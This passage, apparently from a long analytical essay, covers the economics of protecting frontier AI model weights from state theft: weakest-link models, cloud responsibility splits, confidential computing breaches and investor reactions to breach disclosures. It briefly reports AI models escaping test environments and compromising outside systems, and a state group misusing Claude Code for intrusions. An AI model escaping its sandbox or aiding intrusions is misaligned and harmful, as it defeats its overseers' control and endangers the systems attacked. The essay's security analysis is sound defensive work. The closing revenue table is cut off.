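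In the example, if one strong developer lets its risk rise from 5% to 10%, the chance of a theft rises by about 3 percentage points. Without the weak developer it would rise by nearly 5, so the weak developer's presence reduces the harm from relaxing security by less than half. If both strong developers accepted the argument and let their security fall to the weak one's level, an attacker who tried all three would have a 78% chance of getting a model.

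Varian's analysis describes a way to avoid the outcome in which everyone waits. If one member acts first and the others can see what it has done, they reach the best of the levels they could have settled on, because the first mover knows that the others will match it as far as their own interests allow. AI developers lack this visibility because, according to AI Lab Watch, a company has no simple way to demonstrate its level of security.

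### Do thieves move next door?

Security improvements can look more effective than they are when an attacker responds by moving to a less defended target. Suppose two developers are equally secure, and an attacker will try only one of them, with a 20% chance of success. If the attacker picks at random, each developer faces a 10% risk. One developer then improves its security so that an attack would succeed only 15% of the time, and the attacker notices and targets the other. The first developer's risk falls to zero, the second's rises to 20%, and the chance that one of them loses a model is still 20%.

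Displacement can therefore make a firm spend more on protection than the benefit to the group justifies. But the rival has a stronger reason to improve its defences, and if it matches the first developer, the overall risk falls to 15%. Heal and Kunreuther expect this fear of becoming the target to make tipping easier.

Studies of Lojack, a radio tracker for stolen cars, suggest that displacement depends on whether thieves can tell which targets are protected. In the United States, the tracker was hidden in owners' cars with no outward sign. Thieves couldn't identify and avoid the protected cars, so the tracker made stealing any car riskier. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found a sharp fall in car theft where Lojack was available and no appreciable change in other crimes. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*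 reports that thefts had fallen by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark since Lojack's introduction, though other causes may have contributed.

In high-crime areas, an additional tracker brought benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who installed trackers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so the market supplied too few. They contrasted trackers with visible precautions, such as deadbolts and barbed wire, which may just send criminals to a neighbour.

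In Mexico, the same tracker was a visible precaution, because Ford installed it in certain models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18% of the prevented thefts were displaced there. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, which suggests that thieves wanted parts for particular cars. Even advertised protection therefore mostly reduced theft overall, and the thefts it displaced moved to close substitutes.

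Applying the 18% to cyberattacks would be a mistake. Insurers record car thefts, but an intelligence service that fails at one AI company and tries another may leave no record linking the two attempts. None of the thefts on Toner's list involved a frontier model's weights, so there is no known case to check for attackers moving from one developer to another. When Google disclosed in January 2010 that hackers had broken into its systems, it said they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. That looks more like trying many targets than moving on from a difficult one.

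States face different limits from car thieves. By RAND's estimates, a top cyber power can run enough SL4-type operations in a year to attack every frontier developer, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. Displacement is therefore more likely with SL5-type operations. A determined state may also persist where a thief would leave. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up only if its cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is higher than the defender's. A state that reuses its hacking tools has low costs, so a developer can't count on discouraging it.

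The attacker may not know which developer is weakest. If it has one attempt and chooses among the three at random, its chance of success is about 17%. Halving the risk at both strong developers lowers that chance to 15%, while halving the risk at the weak one lowers it to 10%.

Some defences against hacking might benefit everyone, as the hidden trackers did. If a developer catches an intruder and shares details of the intruder's tools, other companies can block them, and a state loses tools it had planned to reuse. The developer that paid for the detection gets only part of the benefit, so, like the car owners, it has too little reason to buy more.

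### Are the models interchangeable?

The weakest-link argument holds only if models are close substitutes. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into a single index of models' abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and during that time a thief who wanted the best model had only one place to get it. No model has led for nearly as long since. In early July 2026, Epoch reported 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median of about seven weeks at the top, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

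The count overstates the turnover among companies because it includes developers overtaking their own models, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place from GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. The size of the gaps between developers is better evidence. In Epoch's mid-2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. Each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide, so the two are far too close to separate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark were each about six points behind. In September, a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026) also had Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, with Meta the third-ranked developer.

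A state that wants a good general-purpose model can therefore choose between at least two developers, and perhaps four if it will accept something slightly worse. But similar overall scores can hide a large difference in one ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help, and that selected partners were using it before its public release. If no rival had an equivalent, a hacking unit could get this ability only from Anthropic, and other developers' security did not matter. Public rankings also omit models that companies keep to themselves, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September.

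Some developers let anyone download their weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with no restrictions on its use, and Epoch gave it 152.7 points, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. On this measure, nobody needs to steal a general-purpose model that is more than about seven months behind the frontier. For a thief, an open release is equivalent to a developer whose weights are certain to be stolen. Other developers' security therefore protects only what their models can do beyond the best free one.

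When models aren't perfect substitutes, an attacker also has a reason to steal more than one, so the strong developers' security matters more. If each theft does separate damage, halving the risk at both strong developers prevents a quarter as much damage as halving it at the weak one, compared with about a sixth when only the first theft matters. Algorithmic secrets may fit this case better than weights do, since a thief can combine methods from several companies. But when all the companies have discovered the same method, the least careful one still sets the protection for it.

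*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the term "weaker link" for cases in which everyone's effort counts but the lowest counts most. These cases fall between the pure weakest link and total effort. An attacker who tries all three developers creates a case of this kind, and "weaker link" is probably the best general description of state theft of model weights.

### Suppliers in common

The example so far assumes that breaching one developer doesn't help an attacker breach another. That assumption doesn't hold for developers that buy chips, software or training data from the same companies. The thieves who hacked Home Depot used a supplier's login, and an attacker might similarly reach several AI developers through one supplier, including those with strong defences of their own.

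Suppose three developers each face a 5% risk of theft through their own systems and another 5% through software they all use. A theft would cost the victim $10 billion. Halving the software risk would reduce each developer's expected losses by about $238 million, or $713 million in all. If the work cost $500 million, no developer would pay for it alone, although together they would gain over $200 million. The supplier could do the work and raise its prices, but as in Tsoy's model, it may capture too little of its customers' savings to justify the expense.

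A shared supplier can also raise the weakest developer's protection. A supplier that builds a secure system can sell it to every customer, so a small developer may get better security than it could afford to build itself. Cloud providers matter most because they may hold developers' model weights.

Finding flaws in shared software is close to a best-shot problem. If any developer finds a flaw and reports it, the software's maker can fix it for all of them, so each has a reason to leave the search to others. AI appears to be making the search much cheaper, which makes it more likely that somebody will do it. According to *The Epoch Brief*, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Mythos. However, a fix protects only the companies that install it, and publishing it can show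 attackers where to look, so a developer that is slow to update becomes the weak link again.

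## Who secures a model that runs in another company's data center?

Most frontier developers rent at least some of the machines that hold their weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four channels through which customers reached its main Claude models in February: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud as it grew and has since also rented from Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Google DeepMind is an exception, because its parent company owns data centers. A spy trying to steal Claude's weights can therefore target staff and machines at several companies, and Anthropic sets the security budget at only one of them.

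### From training to a customer's question

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the developer regularly saves copies in case a machine fails. When training ends, the developer copies the finished file to the sites that will run the model for customers. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on SL5, noted in the talk *Security* that developers also still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was likely to become rarer.

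Storage systems normally keep the model weights encrypted, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. But ordinary chips can't compute with encrypted numbers, so a machine has to decrypt the weights when it loads them. The table shows who usually controls each layer when a developer rents machines and runs its own software on them.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | How a state could exploit it |
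|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | The cloud provider or its landlord | Get an agent hired as a technician |
| Chips and servers | Their makers, then the provider | Tamper with a server on its way to the site |
| Firmware (built-in software that starts and runs each component) | Chip and server makers; the provider installs updates | Plant code that the operating system can't see |
| Virtualization (software that divides a machine among customers) | The provider | Read a customer's memory from underneath |
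| Encryption keys | The developer sets the rules, often in the provider's key system | Use a key without permission |
| Access rights | The developer for its accounts, the provider for its administrators | Steal a login |
| Staff | Each company for its own | Recruit or threaten an employee |

In a managed service such as Bedrock, the provider controls even more. According to Amazon's user guide, an Amazon team runs the accounts that hold each developer's model, and the developer has no access to those accounts. This protects customers' prompts from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring its own weights there.

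Cloud companies call this division shared responsibility. Amazon is responsible for "security of the cloud", meaning the buildings, hardware and virtualization, and the customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", meaning its data, accounts and settings. This makes sense for an ordinary business, since many cloud breaches start with a setting the customer got wrong.

It works less well against a state. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so copying several terabytes of weights takes longer and is easier to notice. A second employee must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic's systems reject a stolen login that comes from outside approved networks. These controls target a thief who gets in through Anthropic's accounts or devices. A technician who works on the layers below Anthropic's systems may not need an Anthropic account, and Anthropic doesn't decide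 who gets that job. Anthropic also relies on the cloud provider's policy tools to enforce some of its own controls, such as the block on copying weights to unapproved storage.

Every layer in the table has an owner with a duty to secure it, but that duty isn't tied to any particular kind of attacker. A provider can therefore do everything it promised and still be unable to stop an intelligence service.

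### Why two careful companies can both do too little

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains why dividing the work can weaken the result. It studies teams whose members' efforts combine into a single outcome, so no one can tell from the outcome who slacked. If the members divide the whole outcome among themselves, no split gets them all to make the effort that would be best for the team. Someone whose extra effort is worth a dollar to the team receives less than a dollar for it, unless the others get none of that dollar.

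Suppose a developer and its cloud provider can each take up to four security measures, at $10 million apiece. Each company's first measure cuts the expected loss from theft by $60 million, its second by $30 million, its third by $15 million and its fourth by $5 million. Together they should take three measures each. What they actually do depends on who bears the loss:

| Who bears the loss | Developer takes | Provider takes | Net saving for the pair |
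|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bears all of it | 3 | 0 | $75 million |
| Each bears half | 2 | 2 | $140 million |
| Each pays the full amount | 3 | 3 | $150 million |

With an even split, a third security measure saves the company that takes it only $7.5 million, so neither company buys one. No other split works either, because each company would need to bear at least two thirds of the loss. In the third row, each company avoids this problem by paying for the whole loss, and the surplus goes to an outsider, such as a government that collects a fine.

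That remedy works only if the companies can pay and somebody notices the theft. If an intelligence service copies the weights and uses them quietly, no one has to pay a penalty.

An even split does nearly as well as the ideal in this example, so I worry less about Holmström's theorem in its pure form than about arrangements close to the top row. Real providers also have their own reasons to take care. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would bear part of the developer's loss. A flaw in virtualization would also endanger all their other customers.

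### What can a contract fix?

A contract can shift some of the loss to the provider, but standard cloud terms shift very little. They typically cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. A developer that rents $5 billion of computing a year could therefore claim up to $5 billion, but its actual claim might be tiny because most of what it would lose from a stolen model is future profit. It would also have to prove which company's security failed. The largest developers can negotiate their own terms, but they keep those terms confidential.

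Other clauses specify the security measures the provider must take, so the developer doesn't have to prove fault after a theft. The developer can require separate machines, background checks for technicians, notice of incidents within hours and a log of every time the provider's staff access its systems. It can also keep the encryption keys elsewhere, although the machine running the model still needs the decrypted weights.

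Such promises are worth more if the developer can check them. Providers usually offer customers an outside auditor's report instead of letting them inspect a site. The audit can confirm that the provider followed its own procedures for hiring and access, but it isn't designed to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited an employee who passed every check. The developer also has no contract with most of the firms that made the server's parts.

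Even a perfect contract would only get the two companies to do what is best for the two of them. Neither has any reason to bargain over the harm a theft would do to everyone else.

### Whose insider is a cloud technician?

A 2025 dispute about Anthropic shows how much can depend on the word "insider". Anthropic's safety policy then required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could substantially help someone do serious harm. In the security part, Anthropic promised strong protection of the weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs and "corporate espionage teams".

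On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. It had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Later that month, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, looked at the regions where customers could use Claude and inferred that copies of the weights sat in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. An executive at one of these companies could give a corporate espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The policy's list of attackers included such teams, and Habryka thought that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own people.

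Jason Clinton, from Anthropic's security team, replied that ASL-3 protections covered cloud environments without exceptions, and that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His colleague Holden Karnofsky instead said the scenario was out of scope, because provider staff with authorized access to the weights also counted as insiders. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA for this broader use of "insider". He thought the main danger from models of that generation was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that provider executives stealing weights would add little to it.

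They also disagreed about how many people Karnofsky's definition excluded. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, where readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy defined sophisticated insiders by access to *systems that process* weights, which many more people have. Karnofsky conceded that he didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way, and said he would push for a clearer version.

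It seems to me that Habryka has the better reading of the text and Karnofsky better explains what Anthropic meant to defend against. Habryka put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%. He argued for taking it seriously on financial grounds. If 30% of a company's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing one raised its chance of having the best by 10 percentage points, the theft would be worth 3% of the company. With a 10% chance of being caught, the theft would be profitable unless getting caught cost more than 30% of the company's value. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that this was not an ordinary business calculation, because executives would be risking prison.

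The wording hardly matters for theft by a state, because the policy already excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, including those that work through a compromised insider. The February 2026 report keeps that exclusion and adds that stopping such attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It still defines sophisticated insiders by their access and doesn't specify who employs them.

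Headcount matters, however, when the attacker is a state. Suppose a foreign service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recruiting any given person in a year. Its chance of recruiting at least one person is about 1% if 100 people are within reach of the weights, and about 22% if 2,500 are. Most of those 2,500 couldn't get the weights out alone, so this calculation overstates the danger, but it shows why a developer should care how many people its partners let near the machines.

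### Would the weights be safer at home?

A developer that moved everything into its own buildings would no longer have to worry about the cloud provider's staff, but it would have to guard those buildings itself. Large cloud companies have been fighting off state hackers for far longer than AI developers have existed, and they spread the cost of guards, custom hardware and monitoring over millions of customers. Amazon says its current servers give its employees no way to log in and read a customer's data in memory. It also runs separate clouds for secret and top-secret government work, where Anthropic offers a version of Claude to users with security clearances.

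Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing a model through the developer's own staff and accounts. Running the model in the developer's own data center adds a separate 5% risk, while a better-defended cloud adds only 2%. The total chance of theft is then 14.5% with the developer's own data center and 11.8% with the cloud. But if the developer puts copies in three such clouds, and a thief can try them all, the total rises to 15.3%, which is worse than using its own data center. Developers have a commercial reason to be in every cloud, because they want to reach the customers there.

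Attackers can recruit staff even at a company with a good reputation for security. Thiergart described Google as a company most people regard as a security leader, but pointed out that a Chinese engineer had taken more than 500 documents related to its chip designs.

### Trusting the chip instead of the technician

Confidential computing, which Brundage wants governments and companies to help fund, would take the provider's staff out of the picture by technical means. It keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the machine, even while the machine works on it. For model weights, it could go like this:

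1. The developer sends the weights to the provider in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The chip produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, of exactly which code is running in its protected part.
3. The developer's key server compares the certificate with the code that it approved, and releases the key only if they match.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected part, where neither the provider's administrators nor the virtualization software can read them.

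The developer now has to trust the chip maker, the approved code and its own key server instead of thousands of people at the provider.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes breaches at two small providers that use this technology to keep customers' prompts private. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the protection worked, but the software inside it was flawed. A function for updating a model's weights could also run code, and NEAR had never set the password meant to guard it. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used a second bug to reach such an unguarded function and ran malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noted the missing password in August, but they missed both steps of the attack.

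Neither service was protecting a frontier developer's secret weights, and a large developer would hopefully set its passwords. But malicious code inside the protected part of a machine could probably read weights as easily as prompts.

Physical access is a harder problem, because provider staff have it. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys and forged attestations using a device placed between a processor and its memory. The device cost under $1,000. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks like this. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a provider's curious administrator than against a technician whom a state has recruited and equipped.

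In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for securing AI and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was among the six measures they ranked most cost-effective. Some of the missing technology is at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a proposal from the company OPAQUE that would tie a model to particular approved machines. The proposal's public demonstration uses made-up evidence instead of certificates from real chips.

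### OpenAI's answer: everyone secures what they control

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments write the division of duties into law. The law would require developers, the services that host and run models, the organizations that offer them to end users, and the users themselves to each secure the systems they control. OpenAI drew partly on its own failures, in which its models had broken out of a test and compromised some of its internal research systems and Hugging Face's.

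Setting each company's required security effort by law has an advantage over dividing up the loss. If someone can check that effort, the provider has to take its measures even when the developer would bear all the damage. A regulator could also account for outsiders' losses when setting the standard, which no contract between the two companies would do.

A rule that required each company to secure its own layer only against ordinary criminals would add paperwork without narrowing the gap against states. Control is also hard to assign at the lower layers. Chip makers aren't among OpenAI's four groups unless they also run a cloud, as Google does, and a provider that installs a firmware update usually can't tell what is in it. Thiergart expects that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will need developers, cloud companies and the government to build a solution together, and a duty to secure one's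 own layer doesn't make anyone responsible for that joint work.

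## Do investors and customers punish a breach?

Even if no contract or law requires it, a company may guard its systems well because it fears that investors and customers would punish a breach. If a theft cut a developer's value by a fifth and sent its clients to a rival, the developer's own loss (*L* in the earlier formulas) would be large, and it would spend heavily on protection. Economists have tried to measure this punishment for more than twenty years, mostly with event studies of share prices.

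### How an event study works

A share may fall on the day of a breach simply because the whole market fell. Researchers therefore begin by estimating how the share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of daily returns before the event:

expected return = α + β × market return

A share with a β of 1.5 tends to rise or fall by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%. α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days, called the window.

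Take a company worth $50 billion that announces a breach. Its β is 1.5 and its α is zero.

| Day | Market | Expected | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.4% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.4% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.5% | −4.5% | −3.0% |
| Day after | +0.2% | +0.3% | +0.5% | +0.2% |
| Total | −0.4% | −0.6% | −3.8% | −3.2% |

The share price fell 3.8%, but a fall in the wider market accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that. The remaining 3.2 points, or $1.6 billion, are the estimated effect of the breach. The measurement period includes the day before the announcement in case the news leaked.

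One company's result is weak evidence. If its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, the three-day total has a standard deviation of about 3.5%, so a fall of 3.2% could easily be chance. Across 100 unrelated breaches, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to about 0.35%, and chance alone would rarely produce an average fall of 1%. A longer window catches slower reactions but also includes the effects of more unrelated news.

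### Falls of one or two percent

Gordon and Loeb, who built the model of security spending, co-wrote one of the first of these studies, *The economic cost of publicly announced information security breaches* (Campbell et al., 2003). Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan followed with *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004). *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) covered a later period.

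| Study | Sample | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 43 breaches at listed American firms, 1995–2000 | Three days | About −2% overall; about −5% when intruders reached confidential data |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 66 internet security breaches, 1996–2001 | Two days | −2.1% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Successful attacks on listed American firms, 2005–2017 | Three days | About −1% when attackers took customers' financial data; little effect otherwise |

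Campbell and colleagues found only limited evidence for the overall fall. The 5% figure was statistically strong, but it rests on 11 breaches. Cavusoglu and colleagues calculated that their 2.1% fall amounted to an average loss of $1.65 billion per breach. The average was that large because the sample included some very large companies at the height of the dot-com boom. They also found that companies selling security products gained an average of 1.36% when another company announced a breach, presumably because investors expected new orders.

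*The impact of information security events to the stock market* (Spanos and Angelis, 2016) reviewed 37 papers containing 45 studies. About three quarters of the studies found a statistically significant effect. That makes it hard to argue that investors ignore security altogether. However, journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and a significant effect can still be small.

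Kamiya and colleagues also found that after the announcement of a breach in which attackers took customers' financial data, sales growth slowed at large firms and retailers, and boards cut chief executives' bonuses. So customers do punish some breaches, but in these cases their own data was stolen, which wouldn't be true if a thief took only a model's weights.

### Is one percent a weak incentive?

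A 1% fall in the value of a $100 billion company is a loss of $1 billion, which would pay for a great deal of security. A small percentage fall alone therefore can't show that the incentive to invest in security is weak, because the incentive depends on the dollars at stake and how much protection they would justify.

The fall can also understate the loss because investors saw it coming. If they already thought there was a 30% chance of a breach that would cost the company $10 billion, the share price had absorbed $3 billion of the loss in advance. On the day of the news it falls by only $7 billion. (It could also fall by more than $10 billion, if investors decide that the company is badly run and that more breaches will follow.)

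Or the loss may really be small. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky, an economist at RAND, analysed a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents. Only a fraction of the records included costs, and in those the typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of annual revenue. By comparison, retailers lose about 1.3% of revenue to shoplifting, staff theft and similar causes. Romanosky concluded that firms may have little reason to spend more on security.

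The median data breach in Romanosky's sample cost about $170,000, but a small number of very expensive breaches raised the average to nearly $6 million. The costs were mainly direct ones, such as investigations, notices to customers and legal claims. These figures are useful to a firm deciding how well to guard an ordinary customer database, but much less useful to an AI developer whose worst case would be among the rarest and most expensive breaches, or missing from the data.

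### Stolen secrets are a different kind of loss

Theft of trade secrets is a closer parallel to theft of model weights, but the evidence on it is much thinner. Theft of card numbers leads to refunds, notices and lawsuits within weeks, while a company whose designs have gone to a competitor may see no effect until the competitor starts selling products based on them. Carr and Gorman (2001), writing in *The Business Lawyer*, studied firms that appeared as victims in early prosecutions under the American Economic Espionage Act and found that their shares tended to fall when the case became public. The sample was small, and investors who learn of a theft through a prosecution also learn that the authorities have caught someone.

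An event study built around the disclosure of a theft can miss an earlier fall in the victim's share price, as it would for American Superconductor. The company made control software and electronics for wind turbines, and its largest customer by far was Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker. In March 2011 an American Superconductor engineer whom Sinovel had recruited copied the software's source code for it. In April American Superconductor announced that Sinovel was refusing deliveries, and its shares fell by about 40% in a day. American Superconductor discovered the theft only in June.

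In 2018, a US jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department put the damage at more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half the victim's workforce. The case shows that the theft of a secret can nearly destroy its owner when the thief is also the owner's main customer, though few AI developers depend so heavily on one customer.

In March 2011, the security company RSA disclosed that intruders had stolen information about its SecurID tokens, the small devices that generate login codes for employees of banks, governments and arms makers. The head of the National Security Agency later blamed China. Within months, attackers used the stolen information to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on replacing tokens and monitoring customers. That was about 0.3% of its revenue that year, and far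 less than the people who relied on the tokens had at stake.

Investors can react sharply when a state's hackers reach a company's paying customers. In December 2020 it emerged that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software manages computer networks. The hackers used it to get into nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds shares fell about 40% within a week, wiping out roughly $3 billion in market value.

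Even that fall measures only what shareholders expected to lose. If customers, courts and regulators had responded in the same way, it would have been the same whether the hackers had read trivial files or military plans. A large fall is therefore good evidence about *L* but almost no evidence about *E*, the harm to everyone else.

### The breaches that firms keep quiet

All of these studies begin with an announcement, so they leave out every breach that stayed secret. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied some of the missing ones in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* They compared attacks that firms disclosed themselves with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later discovered. Withheld attacks were associated with a fall of about 3.6% in the firm's share value in the month of discovery, compared with 0.7% for disclosed attacks.

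Amir and colleagues argue that managers withhold the more serious attacks, so the 3.6% drop partly reflects worse damage and doesn't support the conclusion that firms do better by disclosing attacks. They estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

Suppose the two figures did apply to the same attack. Disclosing it would cost the firm 0.7% for certain, while hiding it would cost 3.6% only if somebody found out. Hiding it would therefore have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19%. Disclosing a more serious attack would cost more than 0.7%, which would give the firm a stronger reason to hide it.

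A criminal who steals card numbers usually sells them, and banks trace the fraud back to the shop. But when an intelligence service uses a stolen model quietly, the chance of discovery may be far below 19%. Amir and colleagues could study only the hidden attacks that were eventually uncovered.

A developer worth $1.3 trillion, about Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading, would lose $27 billion if its value fell by 2.1%, the figure from Cavusoglu and colleagues. If that were all it stood to lose, and every theft became public, the developer in the earlier Gordon–Loeb example would spend about $635 million on extra security. If only one theft in ten became public, its average loss would be $2.7 billion and it would spend about $132 million. The dollar amounts are guesswork, because the 2.1% comes from dot-com-era breaches at quite different companies, but it is clear that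 developers have much less incentive to spend on security when thefts rarely become public.

### What OpenAI told the public in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, according to Cade Metz's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (*The New York Times*, 2024). The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The stolen details may have included some algorithmic secrets, but no model weights.

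The public learned of the hack from Metz's article on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after OpenAI's staff did. One of the company's reasons for keeping quiet was that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. This is consistent with research showing that investors punish firms for losing customer data. American state laws on breach notification also mostly cover personal information, and OpenAI's own research notes were neither. Nor did OpenAI have listed shares whose price could fall. A more charitable explanation is that the leak was minor, and companies don't normally announce every intrusion. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true, which is a general problem with withheld breaches, and they also had to rely on OpenAI's judgment that no government was involved.

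Customers and investors don't seem to have punished OpenAI much after the story came out. In August 2024 it reported 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November, and in October investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the news, but any penalty was too small to see from outside.

Listed companies have less freedom to stay silent. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted a rule that gave them four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Theft of a developer's best model would surely qualify, but theft of a forum discussion might not, even if the discussion was very useful to a foreign laboratory. A company also can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, and the rule let the attorney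 general delay a report on national security grounds.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's listing brought one frontier developer under those rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, describes the company to prospective shareholders. Press accounts of the risk section contain one disclosure that bears directly on spending. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights and intellectual property.

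Anthropic's decision to slow down for security is some of the best evidence against the bleakest version of the racing argument, in which competition prevents any developer from doing so. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. However, it slowed down before it had a listed share price to protect. Its rival OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, so Anthropic may have lost less ground than usual by waiting. The length of a delay also doesn't show how good the new safeguards are, or whether they would stop a state.

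According to CBS News, Anthropic warns investors about state hackers, spies with false identities, and outsiders who could pressure its employees to share sensitive data. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* picks out a state operation from the filing in which the attackers misused Anthropic's Claude Code tool without stealing the model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating the tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets.

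Anthropic warns that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning concerns AI disasters in general and doesn't estimate the cost of a theft, but it does show that Anthropic thinks the worst losses could exceed what it could insure.

Anthropic also told investors that a serious safety incident involving *any* frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring in sweeping regulation, in a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, investors would also punish careful developers for a careless one's incident, which is another loss the careless developer doesn't bear. The punishment would also be harder to measure, because a study that compared the breached company's shares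 with those of other AI companies would subtract the fall they had in common.

Lawyers like long lists of risks because it is harder to sue a company for hiding a danger it disclosed. The warnings also mean some of the expected loss should already be in the share price.

### Can shareholders do anything about it?

Anthropic's shares first traded on Nasdaq at $111.50, against an offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By then, buyers had been able to read about the training delay and the risk of theft for more than three weeks. The jump doesn't show that buyers thought security was fine, because nobody knows what they would have paid without those disclosures.

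It is also too early for an event study of Anthropic. These studies commonly use about 120 trading days to estimate normal returns, so the earliest incident one could cover would be in about May 2027. Even then, it would cover only one company, whose share price is volatile. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites one analyst's fair value of $92 and another's two-year target of $155, while a 2% reaction to a breach would be about $2 a share.

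Unhappy shareholders can sell, but they can't replace the managers. The founders' special share outvotes all public shareholders on ordinary matters, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. A fall in the share price would still hurt the founders. They have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year, so they couldn't easily sell before bad news came out.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people whom its conduct materially affects. In principle, this makes directors consider some of *E* when they make decisions about security. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the customers of a power grid attacked with the help of a stolen model could not.

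### Did customers leave in 2026?

No theft of frontier weights is known, so we can't observe how customers react to one, but 2026 had security incidents of another kind. Anthropic's filing describes four cases in which its models got out of their test environments and into outside computer systems. Anthropic first disclosed such break-ins at the end of July, so about two thirds of its third quarter came after the news.

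| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
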